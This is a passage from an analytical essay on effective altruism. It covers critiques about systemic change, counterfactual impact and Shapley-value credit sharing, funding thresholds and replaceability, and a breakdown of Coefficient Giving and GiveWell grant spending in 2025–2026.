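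One reader doubted the last two, arguing that human welfare has improved more since 1950 than in all earlier history and putting the chance that socialism would have done better at under 1%. Syme had already said that nobody can test this, because there is no socialist version of the same history to compare. Rough numbers still help to locate the disagreement. Suppose socialism has a 1% chance of saving 100 million lives and a 10% chance of causing 10 million deaths. The expected gain and loss are both 1 million lives, so making socialism more likely does no good on average. If the chance of saving 100 million were 5%, it would do a great deal of good. The case can therefore depend on whether the right figure is 1% or 5%, which we are unlikely to learn from any study.

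### Three political versions

Syme accepts that someone with quite different politics could make the same objection, because anyone with a theory of society can accuse effective altruists of ignoring it. Critics have made at least three versions of the objection.

Socialists blame capitalism. Jacobin's *Against Charity* (2015) opposes an individualised "culture of giving" and calls for people to challenge capitalism's "institutionalized taking" instead.

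According to one of Syme's readers, the economist Lant Pritchett also thinks that small aid projects miss what matters, but he wants more capitalism. Syme recalled that Pritchett tests a development project by asking whether rich countries widely do the same thing, a test that a reliable electricity supply would pass but a bed-net campaign would not. Freiman, drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen, argues that faster growth would do enormous good for future generations, and that some welfare spending and price controls on medicines slow it down. He adds that voters like these policies, so reforms that favoured growth might be nearly as hard to achieve as socialist ones. How much growth helps poor people is a separate factual question.

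Angus Deaton, another economist, worries about aid itself. As Côté and Steuwer summarise his argument, aid can prop up oppressive governments, and services from charities can keep states from developing the ability to tax their citizens and provide for them. Deaton's remedy would involve less outside help in such places, regardless of who governs them or what those leaders think of markets.

"Fund systemic change" is therefore too vague to guide a donor. A socialist might pay for a campaign to nationalise a country's mines, while a donor who agreed with Pritchett might pay for one to privatise them. Deaton might prefer that neither sent money. The objection to effective altruists' methods could be correct without giving any reason to choose among these options.

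### Mistaken reformers and opposing campaigns

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathises with effective altruism, raised this problem in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex. Almost no one opposes healing the sick, so the obstacle is a lack of money. Many people oppose a higher minimum wage, and they can raise money too. If effective altruists give $10 million to the Democrats and others give $10 million to the Republicans, the donations cancel out. The same $20 million could have prevented over 5,000 deaths if spent on mosquito nets.

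Alexander wrote much of the post as a dialogue, and one character points out that effective altruists would mostly take the same side. The argument is also weaker if your opponents will spend their $10 million whatever you do, because staying out then saves your money but leaves them unopposed. It makes a good case for a truce, but a truce works only if both sides observe it.

Reformers may also choose the wrong side. Alexander recalls that many educated, progressive people admired the Soviet Union in the 1920s, and many supported eugenics. Srinivasan offered Engels as a model of earning money for a revolution, but Alexander treats him as a warning. Engels chose to fund Marx, the most influential thinker of the age, and in Alexander's judgement the result was mass murder on a global scale. There are more ways to break a system than to improve it, so one such error could outweigh hundreds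 of modest successes.

Alexander thinks a love of numbers could make such errors more likely. People used to counting may back whichever political side can quantify its case, even if it is wrong, and overlook harms to things like social trust. Côté and Steuwer have a different fear, that measurement keeps effective altruists out of politics.

The historical examples are not a fair sample. Côté and Steuwer could point to the American civil rights movement as well as the end of footbinding. The danger also depends on the reform, because a legislature can repeal a bad health law far more easily than a country can undo a revolution. Alexander later wrote in a note on the post that he was no longer sure he agreed with this half of it.

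He was more confident that politics could split the movement. People who agree about malaria may disagree bitterly about immigration. Effective altruists had recently quarrelled over whether a conference should serve meat, and several had threatened to leave. A split would do real harm, though a campaign's benefits might outweigh it, as Alexander allows in his note. The invented health law prevents about 7,400 more deaths than spending the same money on nets. The controversy would have to drive away about $28 million in donations to net charities to cancel that advantage.

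### Which disputes are factual

Freiman puts the burden of proof on radical critics. Donors have given $2 billion through GiveWell, which he says will save more than 200,000 lives, and he thinks the critics need to show that anti-capitalist politics would have saved more. His figures imply about $10,000 per life. Someone campaigning for a health law could try to meet that standard with evidence from similar laws elsewhere, but a revolutionary has no such record to use. That may be as much because revolutions are hard to test as because they are bad.

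Researchers could study Broi's question about returns by comparing what many campaigns for similar laws spent with whether they won. If cheap campaigns nearly always fail and expensive ones often succeed, that would suggest increasing returns, although the comparison would have to allow for popular causes attracting more money. The dates of donations could show whether opponents raise more when a campaign does, as Alexander's example assumes. To judge reformers' record fairly, researchers would need to list campaigns before looking at their outcomes, because people remember the Bolsheviks better than reforms that changed little. Grant records can show whether effective altruists pass over the reforms that Gabriel and McElwee have in mind.

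A donor cannot learn from the record of past campaigns how much uncertainty to accept, or how to weigh a girl's freedom from a forced marriage against another child's protection from malaria. Two donors could therefore agree on every probability and still fund different things.

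## The logic of counterfactual impact: thresholds, replaceability and shared credit

Donors can agree on how much good a charity does and still misjudge how much of that good depends on their own gifts. A gift's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with the gift minus the value of the world without it.

The subtraction has to account for how other people would have reacted. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines the Against Malaria Foundation putting $1 million into a net distribution. Suppose this leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The $1 million then does as much good as $1.2 million of nets, because the added $400,000 of nets replaces work worth only $200,000 of nets. Suppose instead that Britain's aid department would have put $500,000 into the same distribution, but now spends it on something half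 as good. The $1 million then does only as much good as $750,000 of nets.

Those calculations are easy enough for a single donor, but when two donors each calculate their own impact, the totals can look absurd.

### Two donors and 1,000 lives

Suppose a project will save 1,000 lives if Alice and Bob both fund it, and none if either drops out. Without Alice's grant, 1,000 people would die, so her counterfactual impact is 1,000 lives. Bob's is also 1,000. Their impacts add up to 2,000 lives, twice as many as the project saves.

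Now suppose that either grant would have been enough, and Alice and Bob both give. Without Alice, Bob's grant would still have saved everyone, so her impact is zero, and by the same reasoning so is his. Their impacts add up to zero, even though 1,000 people would have died if neither had given. Sempere's historical example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If one of them had not invented it, we would still have it from the other.

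The arithmetic is correct, but Alice's and Bob's separate figures need not add up to what they achieved together. Alice's figure is the difference between the actual world and one in which only she is missing, and Bob's is the difference between the actual world and one in which only he is missing. Their joint impact is the difference when both are missing, which is 1,000 lives in either case.

If Alice is sure that Bob will fund the project, it is useful for her to know that her own counterfactual impact is zero, because she can give her money elsewhere without harming the project. But if Bob is reasoning the same way about her, the project could lose both donations.

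### Dividing the credit

Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory named after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the donors joining one at a time. Write down what each adds on joining, do this for every possible order, and take the average. For Alice it works out like this:

| Order of joining | Alice adds, if both are needed | Alice adds, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 1,000 |
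| Bob, then Alice | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average | 500 | 500 |

Bob's averages are the same, so the shares add up to 1,000 in both cases. The general formula for contributor *i* among *n* contributors is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of people in it, and *v*(*S*) is the good the group would do on its own. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. With two donors, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

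Only this rule meets all four of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the total, people who contribute equally must get equal shares, and someone who adds nothing to any group must get nothing. A person's share in two projects taken together must also equal the sum of their shares in each. These are reasonable conditions for dividing credit, so the claim that a joint result can't be divided without double counting (one form of claim 6) is wrong in principle.

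In practice the answer depends on who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in 500,000 more. The charity and the government are both needed for those 500,000, so the charity gets half of them, at $0.40 per vaccination. But a government is made up of ministries and departments. If ten of them were all needed, the charity would get only an eleventh of the credit, and its cost would rise to $2.20. Nothing has changed except the way we describe the government. (The reminders still look far cheaper than the government's own work, at $17 or $18 per vaccination.)

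The method of assigning credit also affects the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose saving one life requires a donor with $5,000, a charity, an evaluator to recommend it, and Peter Singer to persuade people to give. The donor's counterfactual impact is one life, but their Shapley value is a quarter of a life, which raises the cost per life from $5,000 to $20,000. A charity that switched to Shapley values would look four times as expensive as an equally effective one that hadn't, so the figures are comparable only if everyone uses the same rule and counts contributors in the same way.

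Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could in principle handle projects that achieve nothing until enough people join, but donors to aid projects never, in their view, have the information to calculate it. With 20 contributors, the calculation requires an estimate of what each of more than a million possible groups would have achieved.

### Credit and choice

Sempere argues that donors should try to maximise their Shapley value, as well as use it to assign credit. Say Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If each expects the other to join, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact would therefore choose the joint project and do 15 units of good in total, when they could have done 20.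 Each donor's Shapley value in the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximised Shapley value would fund the separate projects instead.

This works because both of them are still free to choose. If Bob has already sent his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, his money is wasted unless Alice joins to complete it. The total is 15 if she joins and 10 if she doesn't, but she would leave if she compared her half of the credit, 7.5, with the 10 she could achieve elsewhere.

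Derek Parfit had described this kind of error in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on what he called moral mathematics. In one of his cases, which Carter reprints in *Dilemmas*, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save the miners. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could instead save ten other people elsewhere on your own.

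If you join the rescue, only the 100 miners survive. If you leave to save the ten other people, the fifth person takes your place on the platform and 110 people survive. Joining can seem better because you could claim a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, instead of ten. Parfit called this mistaken way of counting the "share-of-the-total" view.

The Shapley value does no better here if you use it in the same way. There are five possible rescuers and any four are enough, so each gets a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, which is still more than ten. This is a problem for Sempere's informal proof that people who individually maximise their Shapley value per dollar will maximise the total. The proof treats every dollar as a separate agent that can go to whichever project offers the highest share, and in the miners' case going where the share is highest means that ten more people die.

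Shares can also mislead in the other direction. In Parfit's companion case there is no fifth rescuer, and you could save 50 other people on your own. Your share of the miners saved would be 25, so if you went by shares you would leave to save the 50, and all 100 miners would die.

Parfit was less clear about whether taking part in something matters when you make no difference to it. He thought that if two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, both act wrongly because together they cause the death. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit's answers conflict. If taking part mattered in itself, you would have at least some reason to stand on the platform, even with a replacement waiting.

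The dispute has since moved to effective altruism. The philosopher Leif Wenar asks whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria, given that other people invented the nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues that Wenar repeats the first mistake on Parfit's list. It compares paying $100 to a person who delivers a life-saving medicine with paying $100 to a robot that does the same. If people share credit and robots don't, paying the robot counts for twice as much, though the patient is no better off.

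The post also takes on a harder case for counterfactual reasoning. Four people can save a hundred miners together, and each of them could save fifty other people alone. If they all go to the mine they save 100, when they could have saved 200. The post's answer is that you have to work out what the others will do:

| What the other three do | Total saved if you join | Total saved if you go alone |
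|---|---|---|
| Join, whatever you do | 100 | 50 |
| Go alone, whatever you do | 150 | 200 |
| Follow your lead | 100 | 200 |

So you should join only if the others will stand on the platform regardless. That is the right advice for one person, but it doesn't solve the group's problem. If each of the four expects the other three to join regardless, all four will join and save 100. Dietz's two donors had the same problem and needed some kind of agreement to solve it.

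One reader of the post suggested that Wenar was talking about how to assign credit, whereas Parfit was talking about how to decide. That would explain much of their disagreement. Even if one more child will die without a donor's gift, Wenar can be right that the donor shouldn't claim full credit for saving a life.

### Double and triple counting

Charities have a practical reason to care about credit, because they use it to raise money. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, recalls that in the 1990s separate teams at the World Health Organization estimated deaths from different diseases. In one poor country, their figures for the four biggest causes of death alone added up to more than the total number of deaths. Savoie, who worked at Charity Science, feared that effective altruist organisations were similarly counting the same donations more than once.

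Suppose four organisations each spend $500 to reach the same person, who then gives $1,000 to charity. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

If the donor needed to hear from all four organisations, all four reports are true. Closing any one organisation would save $500 and lose $1,000, so each is worth keeping as long as the other three carry on. But closing all four would save $2,000 and lose the same $1,000. If hearing from any one would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero and shouldn't claim the donation.

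Several readers replied to Savoie. One defended the separate claims, arguing that an organisation's impact is whatever would be missing without it. Others thought the real lesson was about coordination. In their view, a donor deciding whether to fund one organisation should ask whether the other organisations will do their part anyway. If its success would prompt them to spend more, the donor should count their spending as part of the cost. A funder who pays for all of them should evaluate them together, since adding up the results of each grant would repeat the error.

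A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, doubted that the problem was common. Savoie's example was Fortify Health, a new charity whose founders, early donors and advisers at Charity Science could each claim to have been essential. The commenter replied that without Charity Science the founders might well have started something similar, and that without Fortify Health they would probably have done other valuable work. Once each party allows for that, no one claims 100% of the impact, and the claims are much less likely to add up to more than the total. This is a good reply if organisations actually make these adjustments, and Savoie wanted them to publish their methods so that outsiders could check.

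A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, said that it used to ask advocacy groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change. They would answer "40%", and the commenter had no idea what that meant. Founders Pledge found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without the groups' work.

Founders Pledge has also had to decide how to treat fundraisers that could replace each other. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) describes two organisations that reach the same people, either of which could persuade them to give. If one persuades them first, Founders Pledge gives the other no credit for the donations. But if the second organisation doesn't exist, and would have been founded only in the first one's absence, the first gets full credit. The replacement would have cost about as much to run, so donors as a whole would have been no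 better off.

### Thresholds

Alice and Bob knew whether their grants were needed. Someone who gives $6 to a charity that spends millions can almost never know this, and may suspect that such a small gift changes nothing.

Suppose a charity buys nets at $6 each in containers of 10,000, placing an order whenever it has another $60,000. Most $6 gifts trigger no order, but one in 10,000 completes the sum and triggers an order for 10,000 nets. If you have no idea where the running total stands, the expected effect of your gift is 1/10,000 × 10,000, or one net, which is also the average number of nets per gift. More generally, if one gift in *N* triggers *N* units of benefit, the expected effect of a gift is one unit, the same as the average.

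The argument works only if your gift is as likely as any other to complete an order. Budolfson (2019) disputes the general strategy of answering such worries with expected consequences, and that strategy could fail for a charity. Suppose a charity will run a $10 million campaign this year if donations reach $7 million, because it can cover the rest from its reserves. It expects about $12 million in donations and has never missed its forecast by more than $1 million. Your $6 could matter this year only if donations came to almost exactly $7 million, which is extremely unlikely. Dividing the campaign's benefits by its donations would still make your gift look as effective per dollar as anyone else's.

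### The hidden zero

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, set out the general difficulty by splitting the good that a donated dollar does into three factors:

good per dollar donated = (good per unit of activity) × (activity per dollar of budget) × (budget per dollar donated)

A hypothetical net charity prevents one death for every 500 nets and can deliver a net for $8. If every dollar donated adds a dollar to its budget, preventing a death costs $4,000. But suppose a donor as large as Good Ventures has promised to bring the charity's budget up to a fixed sum. If you give $4,000, the large donor gives $4,000 less, and the budget doesn't change. The last factor, the amount each donated dollar adds to the budget, is then zero, so the product is zero, however good the nets are. A charity can therefore rank first on the other two factors while your donation to it does nothing.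 The result could even be negative if your gift led other funders to withdraw more than you gave.

If a charity already has as much money as it can use this year, your dollar adds to its reserves and doesn't deliver any more nets. Your donation may still have an effect later, because the money can pay for nets next year. It will have none if the reserves keep growing and the charity never finds a use for them.

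Your gift may still have an impact even if a large donor would otherwise have given the money, since the large donor now has $4,000 to spend on something else. Flynn-Do uses a simple model in which all the funders who care about impact agree on what is best and share a budget. In this model, your gift is worth whatever the freed money buys. If the charity is 16 times as good as cash and the funders' best unfunded option is 6 times as good, your gift does 6 times as much good as cash.

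*Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* argues that small donors can roughly match large donors in cost-effectiveness by displacing their money. That depends on the large donor spending the displaced $4,000 well. If the money stays in an investment account for ever, your gift still has no impact. Flynn-Do also admits that real funders disagree with each other and don't adjust their giving dollar for dollar. Some are reluctant to cover a charity's whole budget, so a small gift may bring in more of their money. Others may not notice your gift, so the charity can end up with more than it can use.

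This makes claim 5 hard to settle by argument. The same $4,000 could do its full good, only part of it, or none, depending on what another funder would have done.

### Replaceable people

Jobs raise the same question as gifts. The best-known example, from William MacAskill, is a doctor who saves few lives beyond those a replacement would have saved. In a 2014 paper on replaceability, MacAskill used similar reasoning to argue that people can often do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary than by working for a charity.

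Suppose you could do work worth $60,000 a year at a charity, and the runner-up for the job would do work worth $50,000. Taking the job would therefore add $10,000 a year. If you became a banker instead and gave away $20,000 a year, you would add the whole $20,000, because whoever would otherwise have had the bank job probably wouldn't have donated it.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, promoted this argument and later told readers it had overemphasized replaceability. A charity that can't hire you may leave the post empty or fill it late. And if you take the job and the runner-up adds $35,000 of value somewhere else, your decision is worth $60,000 + $35,000 − $50,000, or $45,000, which makes the charity job better than the bank job.

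The 80,000 Hours commenter in the discussion with Savoie said that the organisation applied such thinking to itself and rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change eventually, and that its advice had brought the change forward by six months to four years. For someone who then works for 40 years, a two-year speed-up is worth about a twentieth of the career.

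Sempere applies the Shapley value to hiring too. If a job does 100 units of good and three equally able people want it, with nothing else useful to do, then each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. The Shapley value gives each of them about 8 units and the organisation 75. Sempere infers that much of the credit for a job belongs to whoever created it. This is a plausible account of who deserves praise, but an applicant who could do 5 units of good elsewhere should do that, since another applicant will do the job anyway.

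### Moving other people's money

Many effective altruists do good by influencing what others give. Abraham Rowe argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (2025) that they should take credit only for the improvement over what the money would otherwise have done.

Suppose one adviser persuades a donor to move $1 million from a project that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105, and another persuades a conventional foundation to move $1 million from a useless project to one that does 10. Each move gains 10 million units of good, although the foundation's new project does only about a tenth as much good per dollar as either of the donor's. Rowe thinks effective altruists would celebrate the first success and barely notice the second.

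Rowe gives the real example of a New York community foundation that paid for work on the welfare of wild animals in the city. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether this was a good use of money when far more wild animals live outside cities. Rowe replied that the foundation can only fund projects in New York, and that it might otherwise have paid for community gardens.

If Rowe is right, an evaluator that revises its recommendations for the same loyal donors every year may mostly be moving money between similar options, and would do more good by attracting new donors. Two objections that Rowe considers could change this conclusion. The best options may differ enormously, so that moving a donor from a good one to a great one would do a lot of good. Skilled people could also spend their time on something else, and a researcher who runs a mediocre project with a conventional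 foundation's money may be giving up a much better one.

Conventional donors are also hard to persuade. Caroline Mills, who has spent ten years in fundraising, commented that their decisions are personal and complicated, and that bringing in new donors can take years and fails far more often than it succeeds. Suppose donors who already care about cost-effectiveness follow an adviser's suggestion half the time, and conventional foundations do so one time in twenty. If each redirected dollar does the same amount of extra good, the adviser would need to approach foundations that control ten times as much money to have the same impact. Rowe had seen no formal analysis of how large the difference is.

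## Grant records: how much goes to systemic change

If effective altruists' methods are biased against systemic change (claim 2), they should fund little of it. In 2015 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that they were already pursuing a good deal of it. His examples included Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which was funding work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy, and other effective altruists who were lobbying for farm animals or advising British officials on aid.

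The list shows that effective altruists don't ignore systemic change altogether, but it gives no amounts, and Wiblin counted generously. He included GiveWell's efforts to make charities more open about their failures, and institutes that study human extinction, which he counted because they take an interest in government policy. The funders' own figures for 2025 and 2026 allow a stricter test.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

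Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving that year at over $1 billion, more than 50% up on 2024. Over $400 million went to improving the lives of people and farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). The amounts for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Combined with what GiveWell received from Coefficient, they give a rough division:

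| Purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI: technical safety, security and building up the field | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million, with months still to go |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | $1 billion committed |
| Farm animals, housing, growth, science, aid policy, fundraising for charities, other health work | about $300 million | – |
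| Everything else, probably including AI policy | about $180 million | – |

The last two rows are what remains after subtracting the others, and several of the totals are given only as "over" a round number, so either row could be off by tens of millions of dollars. AI policy is in the last row because Coefficient's description of its AI total doesn't mention policy, but that placement is a guess. Coefficient counts money when it commits it, so a three-year, $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI falls entirely in 2026.

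Most of the systemic work outside AI is in the $300 million row. Coefficient Giving describes eight funds in that row. Their grantees campaigned for laws to allow more housing in California and Washington State, lobbied for European aid budgets, and set up air-quality monitors in Ghana, whose parliament then passed an air-quality law. Other grantees pressed French and German companies to improve chicken welfare. A newer fund supports research, policy advice and businesses that could speed up growth in poorer countries. None of the eight focuses on immigration, criminal justice or macroeconomic policy, which were Wiblin's opening examples.

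The $300 million also pays for things few people would call systemic, such as tests for sickle cell disease and research on better bed nets.

### Four ways to count

A workable rule is to count a grant as systemic if its main purpose is to change laws, public policy, or the way an industry or institution operates. Grants to deliver goods or services don't count, and neither do most research grants. Three kinds of work are open to argument.

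AI policy work seeks new laws, but mainly to prevent a future catastrophe, whereas Srinivasan was writing about debt, trade and exploited labour. Corporate campaigns for farm animals can change a whole industry without changing any law, though Crary objects that most of them leave industrial farming in place. Technical help to a health ministry can change how a state spends its money, but it requires the government's agreement and doesn't change who holds power.

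The table shows how much of Coefficient's 2025 giving could count as systemic, at most, under progressively looser rules. Help to ministries has no separate row because it is too small a part of the known total.

| What counts | Highest possible share |
|---|---|
| Changes to law and public policy, except on AI | well under 30% |
| Also corporate campaigns for farm animals | 30% |
| Also AI policy | 48% |
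| Also any field that takes an interest in policy, as Wiblin counted | 90% |

The true shares are lower, because each ceiling is calculated as if every grant in a row of the first table were systemic. A more exact count would require reading each grant, since the funder labels grants in its database by cause, not by type of work. Open Philanthropy's entries for 2025 include $324,000 for cage-free egg campaigns in Peru, which counts under every rule but the first, and $218,200 to the group PoliPoli for advocacy on global health aid, which counts under all four rules.

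A socialist could deny that even the first row counts as systemic change. None of the campaigns that Coefficient describes aims to replace markets or redistribute wealth on a large scale, and the housing campaigners want to remove restrictions on what developers can build. Someone who shares Pritchett's enthusiasm for growth would approve of more of this work. So the records show that effective altruists do not ignore institutions, but they largely confirm a narrower charge, that the movement funds reforms within capitalism and does not try to replace it.

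The share may also fall while the amount rises. Suppose the $300 million doubles in 2026 and the "everything else" row stays the same. The doubled sum would be about a fifth of Coefficient's giving, down from 30%, because AI and GiveWell's recommendations are growing faster.

But campaigns are cheap, so a small share of spending could still fund every worthwhile one. In 2026 Coefficient paid $62.6 million for a charity to distribute more than 16 million nets in Nigeria, according to Reid. That is nearly 290 times the PoliPoli grant. Coefficient has traditionally tried to spend until an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another. Suppose $5 million would pay for every worthwhile housing campaign and $500 million for every worthwhile net distribution. A funder that spent about 1% of its money on housing would then have neglected nothing. If the worthwhile housing campaigns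 needed $100 million instead, the same 1% would be a serious mistake. The spending records would be the same in both cases, so judging the split requires estimating what the unfunded campaigns would have achieved.

### GiveWell and health ministries

GiveWell's grants lean much more towards delivering services. In its 2025 grantmaking year, GiveWell approved 131 grants worth $418 million, of which $309 million went to programmes other than its Top Charities. Many of those programmes also deliver services, so the $309 million is not a measure of spending on systemic change. One $3 million grant, for example, pays for treating malnourished children in Somalia.

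GiveWell lists promoting policy change among the purposes of its grants but gives no total for it. Two grants clearly support governments. On GiveWell's recommendation, Coefficient Giving paid $7.8 million for the charity Evidence Action to expand technical assistance to the Indian government. GiveWell also provided about $6 million for "technical support units" in the health ministries of six African countries, to help them maintain essential services after cuts in American aid. Together they make up about 3% of a year's grants. The full share is higher because GiveWell's response to the aid cuts included other advisory work, but there is no indication in its totals that spending on government support comes close to spending on delivery.

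Even the $6 million grant drew criticism from within the movement. *Technical Support Units*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that the grant has little evidence behind it and doesn't fit GiveWell's usual model. GiveWell had argued that the units would be worth funding if they made a few million dollars of government spending 20% or 30% more cost-effective. The critic replied that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any attempt to influence a government, because government budgets are so large that a tiny improvement would cover the cost.

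The critic's complaint about the reasoning has some merit, but it also illustrates claim 2. A funder known for strong evidence loses some of its reputation when it supports a ministry, even if its estimate of the benefit is reasonable. Helping governments finance clinics, buy cheaper generic medicines and extend primary care is among the least radical things the critics want, and $14 million is a small sum for it.

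GiveWell's new money will probably increase the share that goes to delivery. The three recent grants that Reid describes pay for vaccinations, nets and contraceptives, and much of Coefficient's new commitment is reserved for malaria.

### What individual donors choose

GiveWell's donors can choose how much discretion to give it. In 2025 they gave $126 million to the Top Charities Fund, $154 million to the All Grants Fund, which can support a wider range of programmes, and $199 million to the Unrestricted Fund, which can also cover GiveWell's own costs (GiveWell 2026). The last two funds, which received about three-quarters of this money, could in principle pay for policy work.

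This is weak evidence about what small donors want. The totals count dollars, so a few rich donors could account for much of the money, and people who give through GiveWell are not a random sample of effective altruists. Donors may also choose the All Grants Fund because they trust GiveWell's judgement, not because they have a view on policy. Still, the figures suggest that many donors would not object if GiveWell funded more policy work.

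### Does the money stay inside the movement?

Some critics are now more concerned with how much money goes to AI than with the choice between bed nets and reform. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026), Jacob Davis concedes that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better place to give than many charities. But he argues that effective altruists now care less about their principles than about supporting a privileged circle around the tech industry.

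The Jacobin article counts about $840 million in Coefficient grants for 2025, with nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk and about $150 million for global health. The figures come from a database that Foerster (2026) announced in February in *EA Grants Database*. It collects what funders publish, so grants they are late to publish are also late to appear there. A commenter on Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* thought that Coefficient's published records might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Later updates may have filled that gap. If they haven't, the article understates the share going to long-term and existential risk, which it criticizes. Either way, the article's 58% for that share is close to the 60% that Coefficient's own totals imply.

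Jacobin then argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. It isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and it isn't neglected, because the AI company Anthropic has just gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. The article adds that much safety research also makes AI more capable. It concludes that the money reliably pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people who already belong to the movement.

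The argument about neglect is weak because Anthropic's value reflects what investors expect to earn from its products, not how much anyone spends on safety research. The lack of a complete plan also doesn't show that more research would be useless, and Coefficient Giving reports that better AI has made safety experiments easier. The charge that safety research speeds up AI is more serious because it could make the grants harmful, but the grant amounts can't show whether it is true.

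There is some evidence that AI safety funding and jobs circulate within a small group. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to what became MATS, an AI safety training programme, which now says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Coefficient funds many of the organisations in that field, and its chief executive discloses in the 2025 letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. But any new speciality begins with a few people who train and hire each other. Better tests would be whether independent experts value the research and whether newcomers can get funding. On the second point, Coefficient recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

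The article's "increasingly" is also doubtful. A week after it appeared, Coefficient announced its larger commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. If Coefficient gives the full $1 billion it promised for 2026, its support for them will have risen tenfold in a year, while its AI grants will have roughly tripled. AI would make up about a third of its giving in both years. But by 30 November it had given only $373.4 million of that $1 billion, in 30 grants.

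Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. This was true in 2024, when GiveWell directed about $395 million and Coefficient committed $168 million to its main AI work. The gap narrowed in 2025, to $427 million against $351 million, and both organizations expect to reach about $1 billion in 2026. Jacobin gets a different result because it counts only Coefficient, leaving out most of what GiveWell's other donors give. Neither comparison covers every funder, and Rubens's readers disagreed about which funders belong to the movement.

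Other critics object to where the money comes from. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) argues that promises to give away billions don't excuse the reckless pursuit of wealth, and that development economists worked out how to compare programmes long before the movement existed. Both points could be right regardless of how Coefficient divides its grants.

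Peter Singer defends the movement by its results in global health. His October article, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), cites $1.4 billion directed to charities that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the movement only funds itself. However, it doesn't answer Srinivasan, who never denied that bed nets save lives but complained that effective altruists stop there.

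## How charity evaluators estimate what would have happened anyway

To estimate what a grant for bed nets adds, GiveWell has to subtract any nets the Global Fund would have bought anyway and those that some families would have got elsewhere. Surveys help with the families, because researchers can ask how many children sleep under nets long after the last campaign, but nobody can survey the decisions the Global Fund would have made without GiveWell.

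GiveWell used to assume that only about 5% of people would get mosquito nets without a campaign, a figure from trials about 30 years old. But clinics now hand out nets at vaccination and antenatal visits. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that 23% of young children in Nigeria and 29% in Zambia would use a net without a campaign, with Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in between. The correction lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20% to 25% but changed no grant decisions.

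### Counting a government's money

Charities often depend on governments to deliver what they buy. GiveWell illustrated the accounting problem in 2018 with an invented charity that spends $5,000 on pills. The purchase leads the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. GiveWell has used three methods for such cases:

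| Method | Calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: count everyone's spending equally | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10 |
| 2014–2016: count the government's money at half, because it would have done half as much good elsewhere | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Since late 2017: count only the charity's money, and subtract the 250 lives | $5,000 ÷ 750 | $6.66 |

The newest method is the right one for a donor. Suppose a second charity saves a life for $7 without government help. If a donor gives it $5,000, it saves about 714 people and the government still saves its 250, for a total of 964. If the donor buys the pills instead, 1,000 people live. The pills are the better choice, but under both older methods they appear to cost more than $7 a life.

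The $6.66 figure depends heavily on what the government would otherwise have done. If the government's alternative would have saved 750 lives, the pills would save only 250 more, at $20 per life.

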